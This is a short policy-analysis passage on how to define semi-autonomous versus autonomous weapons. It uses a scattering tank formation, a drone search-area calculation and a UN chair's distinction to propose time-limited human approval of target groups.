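Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, thinks that the Pentagon's definitions need tightening rather than replacing. His tank formation, which scatters in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive, shows why. An operator did select a specific group, so the drones seem to be semi-autonomous. By the time they attack, though, they are hunting individual tanks across the countryside. If each tank drives off at 10 metres a second in a direction nobody saw:

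greatest distance = 10 m/s × 1,200 s = 12 km

area to search = π × (12 km)² ≈ 450 km²

The search area of 450 square kilometres is nearly three times the one planned for LOCAAS, which American defence leaders thought too risky to field. The search would need senior review if the operator had simply ordered the drones to look for tanks in that area, but under the present wording it may not, because the tanks were once parked together.

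In September, the UN chair addressed almost the same problem. He explained that a weapon is autonomous if it makes its own choice within a class of targets, but not if people have identified a particular formation for it to attack. This distinction is clearer than the American text, but it doesn't settle Tan's case either, because the tanks began as an identified formation and may have become a class of targets while the drones were in the air.

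A tighter definition could say when the change happens. For example, approval of a group might last only until its members could have moved a kilometre. For tanks moving at 10 metres a second, approval would expire after 100 seconds, enough time for a drone flying at 30 metres a second to cover 3 km. If drones were sent from farther away, somebody would have to watch the tanks and renew the approval, or the drones would have to go through review as autonomous weapons.
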